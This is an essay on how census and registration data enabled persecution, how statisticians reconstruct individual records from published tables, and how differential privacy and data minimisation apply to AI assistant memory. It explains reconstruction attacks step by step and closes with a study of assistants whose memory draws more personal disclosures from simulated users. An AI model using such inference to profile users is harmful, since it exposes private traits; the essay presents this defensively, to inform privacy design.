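Germany's census of May 1939 asked about each person's grandparents. Historians dispute what the Nazis did with the answers. In Tammes's account, Aly and Roth suspected that officials in annexed Austria used the census to draw up deportation lists in early 1941. Exner and Schimany replied that by then the addresses were out of date and nobody had transferred them to a card file. Even so, they think the statistical tables helped officials plan the transports.

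Rwanda had been recording its residents' ethnicity for sixty years when killers used the records in the 1994 genocide. In the 1930s, Belgian colonial officials used a population register to turn "Hutu" and "Tutsi", until then rather loose categories, into fixed identities, as part of a policy that favoured the Tutsi, who became the main victims of the genocide. Ethnicity stayed on identity cards and in the register after independence. Until the killing started, local offices were still sending the capital monthly counts and annual lists of residents by ethnicity. Seltzer and Anderson write that information from this system helped the organisers plan and carry out the killing, though in 2001 historians had yet to establish its role in detail.

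Britain's wartime register acquired new uses without leading to persecution. Parliament created it in September 1939, chiefly to organise conscription, labour and rationing, and every resident received an identity card. By 1950 dozens of government bodies were using the system, and police habitually asked for the card in routine encounters. That December a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to produce his. In *Willcock v Muckle* (1951) the High Court upheld his conviction but criticised the police for using an emergency wartime law for everyday purposes, and the government abolished the cards in February 1952. The register survived because the new National Health Service had adopted it for patient records.

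Many immigrants without legal status in the United States file tax returns, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long assured them that the information was confidential. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied about 47,000 in August. A federal judge suspended the arrangement in November 2025 after finding that it probably violated the law on tax confidentiality, but by then immigration officers had held the addresses for three months.

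### Six tests for an assistant's memory

These cases suggest six questions that a designer can ask about each kind of data an assistant keeps.

1. **Can someone search the store by attribute?** In 1940 a search of Dutch records by grandparent would have taken years. A year later, anyone could do it by looking for the clips. It isn't enough that an assistant offers its users no such search. What counts is whether the operator's staff, or someone with their access, could run one across all accounts.

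2. **Does a record lead to a name or address?** Seltzer and Anderson describe a survey that kept its answers in one file and its respondents' identities in another. A third file connected the two, and the researchers stored it in a foreign country, beyond the reach of domestic courts. Most assistant memories belong to an account with an email address and often a payment card. Removing those details helps less than it would in a survey, because a few remembered facts can be enough to identify the user.

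3. **Can the holder or the state change the purpose?** The United States did it by statute, Germany by invasion, and Britain largely by habit. Good staff are a weak safeguard. In the twentieth-century cases, Seltzer and Anderson found that professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism did more than ideology to make statisticians complicit, and several of those involved were respected leaders in their field. Splitting up the data may not help much either. The Netherlands deliberately keeps its population register decentralised today, but the registers of 1941 were already municipal, and every municipality cooperated.

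4. **Would totals alone enable harm?** An operator that never releases a transcript might still publish or sell counts of what users discuss, by town or by employer. A count of employees at one warehouse who ask about forming a union could be enough for the employer to act on.

5. **Can someone destroy the store in time, including the copies?** When Italian forces withdrew from Athens in 1943, they destroyed their lists of Jewish residents. The Germans demanded a new list from the Jewish community, whose leaders refused, and then had to order people to come and register in person. The first deportation from the city took place in March 1944. In an assistant, the copies include backups, logs, chats that human reviewers have saved, exports and whatever connected apps have received. The deletion also has to work when the operator is unwilling to help, or is no longer in charge.

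6. **Was the field needed at all?** Soon after the war, the Dutch authorities removed religion from both the census and the population register. A French law of 1978 restricted the computer storage of personal data on racial origins, political and religious opinions, and union membership. A field that nobody recorded needs no further protection.

The last test has the strongest historical support but is the hardest to apply. Seltzer and Anderson raise two objections to it. Nobody can be sure in advance which fields will become dangerous, since persecutors have sometimes targeted city dwellers, educated people or everyone who could read. And some vulnerable groups want the state to record them, because they need the figures to prove discrimination. Assistants present a similar trade-off, since a user with a serious illness may gain more than anyone else from an assistant that remembers the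 illness.

### Where the comparison is weak, and where it is too mild

Citizens had to appear in a population register, whereas people choose to use an assistant. They can leave, lie to it, or divide their questions among several products. No assistant covers a whole population, and the registers were powerful largely because of their coverage. A list drawn from chat histories would miss everyone who uses a rival product or never mentioned the trait in question. Seltzer and Anderson recommend sample surveys over full counts because a sample can't produce a complete list of a group. This protection weakens as an assistant's share of the population grows, and people have less choice when memory is on by default or an employer requires the product.

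A private company also stands between an assistant's records and the state, and it can challenge a request in court, which a municipal registrar under occupation could not do. But private ownership didn't keep lists safe during the war. The SS had a stolen membership list of the Jewish community for the first round-up in Rome, in October 1943. In Denmark, the Germans raided the Jewish community's offices for names and addresses, and found little only because the community's board had moved the papers to public archives.

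The data also differs in form. A register has a fixed field for each fact, and an official has often checked the entry. Chat histories are loose text, so searching them for people in a particular group would wrongly include many others. The Dutch registration order at least let people who doubted their classification ask for a review. People classified from their chat histories couldn't ask for one if they didn't know they had been classified.

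In other respects, assistant memory is more dangerous than the registers were. A Dutch card held little more than civil status, address and religion. Assistant memory can include a person's diagnoses, debts, fears and political doubts, along with facts about friends and relatives who never used the product. Much of this is information no government has managed to collect by questionnaire.

Searching records also takes far less human labor now. Lentz could tell the occupiers that tracing ancestry would take years because people would have to read the old records one by one. A language model can do that reading. If a million users each have a stored summary of 1,500 words, or about 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the collection totals 2 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens, asking one yes-or-no question about every user would cost $200.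 The answers would contain errors, but the search would need no new field, no clips and no cooperation from the people on the list.

The Dutch registration required work from more than a thousand municipalities, and each mayor and clerk had at least a chance to delay it, falsify an entry or warn someone. A handful of employees with access to a central store of user profiles could run the equivalent search in an afternoon, and users would see no form, notice or letter on an identity card to tell them it had happened.

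## How census tables gave away individual records

The tables that the Census Bureau gave the military in 1942 showed where a group lived without describing anyone in particular. But if an office publishes enough tables about the same people, someone can work backwards from the totals to individual answers. Statisticians call this a reconstruction attack. Older methods of disclosure limitation did little to prevent it, because each relied on an assumption about what an attacker already knew.

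### Five older protections

The simplest method is to remove names. This works only if no attacker can match the remaining fields to a list with names, as is also true of an assistant's profile. Marketing companies sell lists of names with addresses, sexes and birth dates.

Coarsening replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age band or a whole county. The Census Bureau coarsened the sample of individual records it published from the 2010 census, identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people, according to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023). It set no such minimum for its tables because it believed that adding people up protected them enough. Coarsening works only if an attacker can't narrow the broad group using other facts or a table that divides it differently. If one table has a band for ages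 20 to 24 and another has one for 22 to 29, a person who falls in both is 22, 23 or 24.

Suppression leaves small counts blank. Suppose a table shows that 12 of 20 households own their homes and 7 rent, but leaves blank the number living rent-free. The blank must be 1, so the census office has to hide a second figure too. Even then, the protection fails if an attacker can find either figure in another table or by asking the neighbours. Suppression can also remove most of the useful data. Abowd and colleagues calculated that the 1980 rules would have blanked out up to 87.7% of the 2010 block tables for drawing voting districts.

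From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the locations of similar households. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* gives the example of a white couple on Liberty Island, New York, whose 2010 data the Bureau swapped with those of an Asian household. Anyone who looked up the island would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the couple. Swapping is also meant to protect the households that aren't swapped, by leaving attackers unsure which ones were. But 96.4% of records in the swapped file still matched the originals on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, so an attacker who ignored swapping would rarely have been wrong.

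The last method, k-anonymity, measures how well people blend in. The designer picks the quasi-identifiers, which Reuben (2022), in *privacy technologies II*, defines as non-sensitive attributes that may identify someone in combination, such as gender, age and postcode. The designer then coarsens or removes records until each one left shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, an attacker who knows someone's gender, age and postcode will find at least five records that fit.

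K-anonymity assumes that the designer has guessed correctly which fields the attacker can look up. An attacker who also knows the month of a person's operation may be able to pick out that person's record from a group of five. If all five people have the same illness, the attacker learns it without picking anyone out. Two k-anonymous files can also be unsafe together. Suppose a patient attends two clinics for the same illness, and five records in each clinic's file fit that patient. If only one illness appears in both groups, it is the patient's.

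### Solving a block by hand

Suppose an office reports that a block has three residents, with a median age of 34 and a mean age of 27. If nobody is older than 110, there are 234,136 possible sets of three ages before taking the median and mean into account.

The median is the middle age, so one resident is 34, another is 34 or younger, and the third is 34 or older. That leaves 35 possible ages for the youngest and 77 for the oldest, which makes 2,695 possible sets of ages.

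The three ages add up to 81, since their mean is 27. Subtracting the median age of 34 leaves 47 for the other two people. The older of them is at least 34, so the younger is at most 13. Only 14 sets of ages remain, from (0, 34, 47) to (13, 34, 34).

Now the office adds a table by sex, which shows two female residents with a mean age of 18. Their ages add up to 36. They can't be the youngest and oldest residents, whose ages add up to 47, or the two oldest, whose ages add up to at least 68. They must be the youngest resident and the 34-year-old, so the block contains a girl of 2, a woman of 34 and a man of 45.

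Rounding would have helped only a little. If the office had rounded both means to whole years, six sets would have fit, but all six contain a girl of 1 or 2, a woman of 34, and a man between 44 and 47.

Outside knowledge can replace a table. A neighbour who knew that the man was 45 could have worked out the child's age from the first three facts alone by subtracting 45 and 34 from 81.

### Too many accurate answers

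Attackers can also reconstruct records from statistics about larger groups. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, modelled a database as a list of yes-or-no entries, one for each person. An attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group are a yes, and the database's owner can make each answer slightly wrong. Dinur and Nissim proved that if the owner gives too many overly accurate answers, the attacker can recover nearly the whole list with a practical amount of computing. To prevent this in a database of *n* people, the errors have to be on the order of √*n*, which is 100 for 10,000 people.

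The attacker eliminates wrong guesses at the list by comparing the counts they imply with the owner's answers. For example, a guess might be wrong about 400 people, with 200 false yeses and 200 false noes. In a random half of the population, these mistakes partly cancel, but they still typically shift the count by about 10. If the owner's answers are never off by more than 2, a guess whose count differs from the answer by 10 can't be right. With enough questions, the attacker can rule out every guess that isn't nearly correct.

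### The experiment on the 2010 census

The Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables. Abowd and his colleagues, all Bureau employees or contractors when they did the research, used 34 of those sets. The tables for blocks gave counts by race, by Hispanic origin, and by sex and age, with separate sex and age tables for the main racial groups. The tables for census tracts added single years of age. The researchers' software looked for a set of individual records that would add up to every figure in those tables.

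One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables together show, without any need for software, that he was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, twelve Black and four white. One table showed that only one man there was aged 67 to 69, and another showed that he was white. Anyone who knew a male resident of that age would therefore learn the race on his census record. Only one set of records for all 16 people is consistent with the tables.

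The researchers checked every block for this kind of certainty by calculating how far any two solutions could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people or 31% of the population, only one solution was possible. These reconstructions exactly match the records in the swapped file, except that ages over 21 are in bands, mostly of two to five years. An attacker could confirm all of this from public data. Reconstruction does not always require a government's computers. FCW's *Census Bureau data susceptible to ‘reconstruction attacks’ exposing individual data, report claims* (2023) describes a separate attack on census statistics, by computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, that could run on commercial laptops.

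Nationwide, 91.9% of the reconstructed records matched the original, unswapped records on age band, but only 46.6% matched on exact age.

A reconstructed record has no name, so the researchers looked for people with the same block, sex and age in two other files. One held commercial data from around 2010. The other took its identities, blocks, sexes and ages from the census itself, to represent an attacker with excellent information. The researchers copied the race and ethnicity from each reconstructed record to the person it matched, and counted a re-identification as confirmed if both matched that person's census record. They confirmed 68.5 million re-identifications with the commercial data, or 23.9% of the people in that file, and 208.5 million with the census-quality data, or 75.5%.

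### Chance, or disclosure?

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), Ruggles and Van Riper objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with guessing. In the version of the experiment they examined, 46.5% of reconstructed records matched somebody on the same block by exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with random people and found that a random combination of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 40.9% from guessing, not far below the Bureau's 46.5%.

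*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) made a similar argument using real 2010 census data. It called the guessing method a "simple inference non-attack" because the method yields only the kind of conclusion that census data is supposed to support.

The latest version of the Bureau's paper confirms that guessing does about as well overall as reconstruction. With the commercial data, assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block gives 76.3 million confirmed matches, more than the reconstruction does.

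The Bureau's reply concerns people who differ from their neighbours. Suppose a block has nine white residents and one Asian resident. An attacker who guesses "white" for everyone is right nine times in ten, and the guess would work just as well if any one of the white residents had skipped the census. But it is wrong for the Asian resident. The attacker could learn that person's race from the tables only because the person's own answer is in them.

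To measure this, Abowd and colleagues selected 3.4 million people who lived in blocks with only one solution, differed from their block's most common race and ethnicity, and were each the only resident of their block in their sex and age band. The table shows how often each method was right when it produced an answer.

| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, census-quality data | The 3.4 million, commercial data | The 3.4 million, census-quality data |
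|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guessing at random in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Guessing can't explain the reconstruction's success with this group. More swapping wouldn't have protected them well, because the attack was still right about three-quarters of the time after the researchers swapped half of all households. But the group is small. The attack correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 2.3 million of its members with census-quality data and for 560,000 (about one American in 550) with the commercial data.

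Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected instead that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each gives people different identities. But some blocks have only one solution, and nationally no alternative reconstruction could change more than 20.1% of the records. Ruggles also argued, in a reply to a critic, that an investigator would give up after realising that most of the reconstructed data was wrong. Most of the exact ages are wrong, but an investigator could concentrate on the blocks where the solution is certain.

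Both sides accept that census tables can be turned back into individual records, which leaves the question of whether this harms anyone. In blocks with fewer than ten people, the Bureau's early reconstruction got all four characteristics right about 20% of the time, while random guessing got age and sex alone right only 2.6% of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20% to the main table's five-year age groups, since a guess at the exact year will be right one time in five. They add that anyone can rearrange this table into individual records "with near-perfect accuracy".

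The critics think reconstructing census records doesn't matter, because the answers are not very sensitive and are often available from voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household that exceeds its lease's occupancy limit, though they didn't reconstruct any of these. The critics have shown that the headline totals are poor evidence of a breach, but the Bureau has shown that its tables determined the records of 97 million people and exposed the race and ethnicity of some who stood out from their neighbours. The Bureau's experiment was a simulation, so it isn't evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

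### Many summaries of one person

An earlier version of the reconstruction used 32 sets of tables and found a single solution for blocks containing 82.9 million people. Adding two more sets, both about race, raised that number by 14.3 million. A reviewer looking at either set alone could not have seen this effect, because it depended on the other tables.

An assistant's memory can give away information in the same way. Suppose the assistant sends short summaries about the nurse with ulcerative colitis to three connected apps. It tells a recipe app that the nurse sometimes needs low-fibre meals, a calendar app that the nurse has a two-hour hospital appointment every eight weeks, and a travel app that the nurse wants a seat near the toilet. None of these facts identifies an illness, but a company that owned all three apps could make a good guess. A rule against sending diagnoses to apps would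 have allowed all of these summaries.

Subtraction can also reveal what an assistant remembers about one person. If a workplace dashboard shows that five members of a team have asked the assistant about fertility treatment, but only four when the manager is excluded, then the manager has asked. Someone with copies of a user's summary from before and after a deletion can compare them to see what the user wanted to remove.

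The comparison with census tables has limits. An assistant's summaries are loose text and can be wrong, so an attacker usually can't prove that only one profile fits them. But the summaries often come from a single account, so the attacker may not have to work out which records belong to the same person, which is a large part of the work in a census attack.

A designer therefore has to judge each release together with everything the recipient already has. This requires a log of what each recipient, such as an app or employer, has received, but even a complete log would omit what recipients learned elsewhere or passed on to one another. Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau adopted for the 2020 census, limits how much all the protected releases together can reveal, whatever else the recipients know.

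## What noise protected and cost in the 2020 US census

Before releasing its 2020 tables, the Census Bureau added random errors, or noise, to the counts, under a published limit on how much the tables could depend on any one person's answers. The Bureau had concluded in 2017 that its older methods would not protect the 2020 census, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). The system survived a lawsuit and years of complaints from data users. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise from future releases.

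### The definition and one noisy count

Differential privacy compares two datasets, called neighbouring datasets, that are identical except for one person's record. In some versions of the definition, one dataset lacks that record. In the version the Bureau used, both have the same number of records, but one person's answers differ.

Let M be a method that turns a dataset into published figures with the help of some randomness. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set E of possible results,

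P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much more likely one person's answers can make any result, compared with different answers from that person. Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, sets the limit. The probability of a result can rise by about 11% at an ε of 0.1, 2.7-fold at 1, and 148-fold at 5. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, and it is zero in the strictest form of the definition.

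The definition limits only what readers can learn about a person because that person's own record went into the tables. It doesn't prevent guesses based on other people's answers, such as assuming that someone on a mostly white block is white.

Suppose an office wants to publish how many people in a town have a certain illness. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the office can meet the definition, with a δ of zero, by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution. This distribution peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The standard deviation of the noise, a measure of its typical size, is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε is 1.

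On a count of 10,000, an error of 1.4 is about 0.014%, which hardly anyone would notice. On a count of one, the error is larger than the count, and the office could easily end up with 3 or −1. An attacker who knows the health of everyone in town except one resident could use an exact count to work out by subtraction whether that resident is ill. If the attacker starts with an estimate of 50%, the noisy count can multiply the odds by at most 2.7, which would raise the estimate to 73%.

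The ε values of separate releases add up. If the office publishes the same count ten times, with fresh noise and an ε of 1 each time, the total is 10. An attacker can average the ten figures, which cuts the typical error from 1.4 to about 0.45, and can then usually tell whether the last resident is ill. To keep the total at 1, the office has to give each release an ε of 0.1, which raises the typical error in each to 14. Reprinting an existing noisy figure, or doing further calculations with it, adds nothing to the total.

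Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, contrast this gradual loss with suppression, where one extra fact can let an attacker fill in many of the blanks. They add that an office can publish its code and the size of its noise without weakening the protection, as long as it keeps the random numbers secret. The Bureau could never publish the details of swapping, so researchers could not allow for the errors it caused.

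### From the nation down to the block

For the redistricting tables, which states use to draw voting districts, the system worked as follows.

1. The Bureau took its confidential file of edited responses, with one record per person, and counted people at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. It sorted them by type of residence, voting age, Hispanic origin and race, which gives 2,016 possible combinations in each of 5.9 million blocks.
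2. It added noise to each count. The noise came in whole numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, which produces fewer very large errors than Laplace-style noise. At this stage some counts were negative, and the counts for smaller areas didn't add up to those for larger ones.
3. It held a few figures exact. These were the total population of each state, the number of housing units in each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons and college dormitories. The number of people living in those buildings still received noise.
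4. Software looked for the table of non-negative whole numbers that best fit the noisy national counts. It then found state tables that added up to the national one, county tables that added up to each state, and so on down to the blocks.
5. The software wrote out the result as an artificial file with one record per person. The Bureau made all its tables from that file, so they agreed with one another.

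The mathematical guarantee does not cover the exact figures. The Bureau kept state totals exact because the Constitution requires a count for dividing House seats among the states. It treated the numbers of homes and group quarters as already public, since local governments use them to help correct its address list.

Working at every level keeps block errors from accumulating in larger totals. Abowd and colleagues give an example in which the Bureau uses its whole budget on blocks, and each block count has a typical error of 1. The sum of all 5.9 million blocks would then have a typical error of about 2,400. If the Bureau instead divided the same budget equally among the six levels, the typical error would be about 2.4 at every level, including the national total, which is slightly worse for blocks but far better for large areas.

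### What a budget of 17.14 promises

The Census Bureau (2021) announced an ε of 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing units, or 19.61 in total. These figures assume a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, one in ten billion. The Bureau did its accounting in a related unit, rho (ρ), which suits bell-shaped noise, and allotted a ρ of 2.56 to the data on people and 0.07 to the data on housing units. Each value of ρ corresponds to a range of pairs of ε and δ, and the published pair is one of them. The total of 19.61 is slightly too high, because adding the rhos and then converting to ε is more accurate than adding the epsilons.

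The headline ε of 17.14 alone guarantees very little privacy for an individual. It allows one person's answers to make a result about 28 million times more likely. Within that limit, someone who started out thinking there was a one-in-a-million chance that a person had given a certain answer could end up 97% sure.

Abowd and colleagues reply that relying on a single pair of ε and δ gives "a very incomplete analysis" of the protection. The limit must hold against an attacker who already knows everyone else's answers, and it covers all counts at all six levels together. The Bureau allocated most of the privacy budget to larger areas, where one person is hard to pick out. The table compares the final settings with those of a test version from April 2021. The errors come from applying the final settings to the 2010 census.

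| Level | Share of person budget, April 2021 test | Share of person budget, final | Average error in total population, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0 |
| State | 14.9% | 35.1% | 0 |
| County | 7.6% | 10.9% | 1.8 people |
| Tract | 5.0% | 16.8% | 1.9 people |
| Block group | 16.8% | 30.6% | 16.0 people |
| Block | 50.7% | 4.0% | 4.9 people |

States received a large share of the person budget even though their totals were exact, because the Bureau also had to divide many states' populations between American Indian and Alaska Native areas and everywhere else. That division took about 32% of the budget. Block groups have larger errors than blocks, probably because the system measured specially drawn block groups that differ from the published ones.

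The 4% for blocks supports the defenders' best argument. If someone had lived on a different block in the same specially drawn block group, only the block-level counts would have changed, and those account for a ρ of about 0.10. The simple conversion ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives an ε of about 3.2. The person tables can therefore make one of those blocks about 24 times more likely than the other as the person's home, rather than 28 million times. The same calculation for the April test version gives an ε of 7.5, so the Bureau raised the total budget after the April test but hid people's exact location better.

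This narrower limit doesn't apply to race, which the Bureau counted at every level. It also doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from the exact figures. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the system's effects on redistricting, calls the system's overall privacy guarantees "poorly understood". The defenders have good evidence that small-area noise makes people harder to pick out, but that evidence comes from how the Bureau divided the privacy budget, and no one could have predicted it from the total alone.

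### Who lost accuracy

The Bureau ran test versions of the system on 2010 census data and published the results, so outsiders could compare the noisy tables with the original ones. Many outsiders thought the errors were too large. *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities in the United States* (Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery, 2020) recalculated death rates using noisy population counts. The rates changed more for Black and Hispanic people than for white people, and more in sparsely populated areas, because an error of a few people matters more when the group is small.

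Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, examined the April 2021 version of the noisy data and simulated district maps. They found that the data systematically undercounted precincts with a mix of races or political parties. They also warned that districts with equal populations in the noisy data could actually be unequal enough to break the rule of one person, one vote, as courts currently interpret it. Despite the noise, they could still predict individuals' race accurately. Differential privacy permits such predictions if they rest on patterns among other people, but many users had accepted less accurate data because they believed the noise would prevent these predictions.

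The undercount of mixed areas comes mainly from how the software corrects the counts after adding noise. Suppose ten blocks have 20 Asian residents between them, all on one block. Noise pushes some of the nine zeros up and others down, and the software then raises the negative counts to zero. If those nine blocks end up with 8 Asian residents and the total for the ten has to stay near 20, the tenth block falls to about 12. Mixed areas are more exposed to this because they have more categories that can lose people, while an area where nearly everyone belongs to one group has many empty categories that can only go up.

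In *New DAS Phase*, the Census Bureau at first blamed the errors on the low privacy-loss budget it had kept fixed for all its tests, with an ε of 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing. The Bureau raised these to 10.3 and 1.9 in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). After a month of public comment, a committee of senior officials met for a total of four and a half hours over six days in June 2021 and settled on 17.14 and 2.47. Most of the increase went to counts of total population and of race by ethnicity in block groups and larger areas. The Bureau also changed the software to reduce errors in tribal areas, small towns and racially mixed places. It refused requests for almost exact block counts because they would have made the protection useless.

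The changes reduced the bias but did not remove it. When Abowd and colleagues ran the final settings on 2010 data, counts for the most racially mixed fifth of block groups were an average of 2.9 people too low, and counts for the least mixed fifth were 1.7 too high. Unpopulated blocks gained an average of 2.7 residents. Half of the blocks with at least 1,000 people lost 26 or more. Blocks with one to nine residents had an average error of 3.3 people, so a block of five could easily appear as eight.

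For counties, the errors from noise were much smaller than those any census makes by missing people or counting them twice. Noise caused an average error of 1.8 people per county, compared with 117 in a simulation that repeated the 2010 census with the same rates of mistakes, and 964 in another that modelled overall undercounting and overcounting. For blocks, noise caused an average error of 4.8 people, compared with 1.5 and 5.4 in the two simulations. The noise is therefore small enough to ignore when planning services for a county, but not when studying a single block.

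For redistricting, the Bureau aimed to keep the share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of the true census share in at least 95% of areas with 500 or more people. The final settings met this target even for places with only 200 to 249 residents. *Census TopDown* also found, using reconstructed data for Texas, that the noise was unlikely to stop mapmakers from balancing district populations or detecting racially polarised voting. This doesn't answer Kenny and colleagues' point about exact equality, since courts have sometimes judged congressional districts on much smaller differences than mapmakers can detect in the noisy data.

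Republican state officials in Alabama sued in 2021 to block the new system, but a federal court declined to stop it that June. The case was later dropped, and states drew their voting maps from the noisy data, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

### The ban and the 2030 census

The dispute returned in 2025, when America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued to force the release of new 2020 results. The lawsuit challenged differential privacy even though the state totals contained no noise. A three-judge court ruled that the group had sued too late. The group then filed a new case challenging a different statistical technique.

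The Department of Commerce imposed the ban in *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an administrative order that took effect on 4 June. It declares any use of noise inconsistent with the department's policies and makes coarsening the preferred method. The Bureau may suppress figures only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or coarsening would largely ruin the statistics. The department gave the public no chance to comment first, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

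Bureau officials told a conference in August that the ban covers swapping and most uses of synthetic data as well as differential privacy (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*). It still allows probabilistic rounding, in which chance decides whether the Bureau rounds a figure up or down. Although this also puts random errors into published figures, officials consider it acceptable because it leaves the underlying records intact.

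The department argues that noise undermined public confidence in its statistics. Users did distrust the noisy tables, which gives this argument some support, but the department gave no examples of the "indiscriminate" noise it had complained of when NPR asked for them. Bureau officials added that noise changes the figures in ways that are hard to explain to users, and that how to balance detail, accuracy and confidentiality is a policy question. Jarosz and colleagues report that at least three people in the conference audience replied that putting accuracy first may be a policy choice, but that the choice of method is a technical one for the agency's experts.

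The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said that the confidentiality law still forbids publishing anything that would let someone identify people, including by reconstruction. If so, the Bureau would have to publish fewer or broader tables than in 2020 if it stopped adding noise. Officials noted that the last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no counts of voting-age people, and block figures for only some areas. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find less detailed 2030 data unusable. Jarosz worries that counties with a couple of hundred residents could lose their data altogether.

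Some effects have already appeared. In August 2026 the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its main yearly survey of households. Jarosz and colleagues also cite leaked plans in which the ban is a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau promises test data for 2030 in mid-2027, so nobody can yet measure how much detail the new tables will lose. A new president could also revoke the order before the count.

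Each of these methods makes the data less accurate or less complete for someone. Differential privacy gave small and mixed areas less accurate figures, and suppression may leave them with none. Swapping secretly moved the records of unusual households. Whoever chooses among these losses should do so openly. In 2021 the Bureau published its privacy budget, its code and several rounds of test data, which let outsiders find the bias against mixed areas and get it reduced. The 2026 order states that accuracy comes first, but the department issued it before showing which places would lose their statistics. A designer who adds noise to an assistant's memory or removes detail from it faces the same choice, and should test which users get worse answers as a result.

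### What the noise never covered

The noise protected only the statistics the Bureau published. The Bureau still has a confidential file of people's answers without noise. Abowd and colleagues call this the trusted-curator model, in which an organisation collects and keeps the true answers and protects only what it releases. An employee with access to the file, or a thief who copied it, could read the answers directly instead of inferring them from the published tables.

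A smaller ε can't help with this, because ε describes only the published output. Computer security and the law that makes census answers confidential protect the file itself. Congress set aside an earlier version of that law in 1942, and the Secret Service then obtained names and addresses. If Congress did so again, officials could search the 2020 file for everyone of a particular race on a particular street, whatever the value of ε. Similarly, if an AI company can read its users' chats, adding noise to the statistics it publishes doesn't protect the chats themselves.

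People who don't trust the curator can use the local model of differential privacy, in which each person adds noise to their data before handing it over. An early example is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects. For a yes-or-no question at an ε of 1, each person can give the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27%. The organisation can estimate the total by correcting for the known share of false answers, but it never learns whether any particular answer is true.

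This protects the stored answers as well as the published total, but it makes the estimate much less accurate. With 10,000 people, the estimated number of yeses would typically be off by about 96, compared with 1.4 if a trusted office had collected the true answers and added Laplace noise to the total at the same ε.

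## Storing less: selection, redaction, expiry and deletion

Storing less protects the chats and memories themselves, which adding noise to published statistics does not. If a fact isn't in the store, the operator can't put it to a new use, a government can't demand it, and an attacker can't steal it. But users then have to repeat themselves and get less personalized answers. A designer has to decide whether to store each fact, in how much detail and for how long, and make sure that deletion reaches every copy.

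### Whether to write a fact at all

The strictest workable rule is to remember only what the user asks the assistant to remember. In the ChatGPT accounts that Dash and colleagues studied, this rule would have prevented about 96% of the memory entries. It would also have removed most of the convenience, because users would have had to predict which details would matter later. A looser rule excludes certain subjects, as Claude does by default with health. The filter that applies such a rule may miss an illness implied by a request for recipes, or drop an allergy that the user needed it to keep.

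Neither rule protects users much while the operator keeps full transcripts. If a user mentioned a surgery only in an old chat, an intruder who gets the assistant to print its memories won't find it. But the operator can still search the chat, a government can demand it, and a thief can copy it from the servers.

What ends up in memory also depends on what users say, and an assistant that uses its memory changes that.

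### How an assistant draws out more facts

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated long-term use of an assistant by 300 artificial users. Each user had 24 attributes, including age, occupation, income, citizenship, disability and health insurance, copied from one respondent's published record in the Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, who each made 80 everyday requests, one per session. They tested four models as the assistant, two commercial (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and two open-weight (Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek's V4-Flash).

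In both conditions, the assistant's model added a summary to the user's record after each session, but the assistant could read that record in later sessions in only one of them. The model then tried to infer all 24 attributes from the full record. Both conditions kept the same kind of record, so any difference had to come from how memory changed the conversations.

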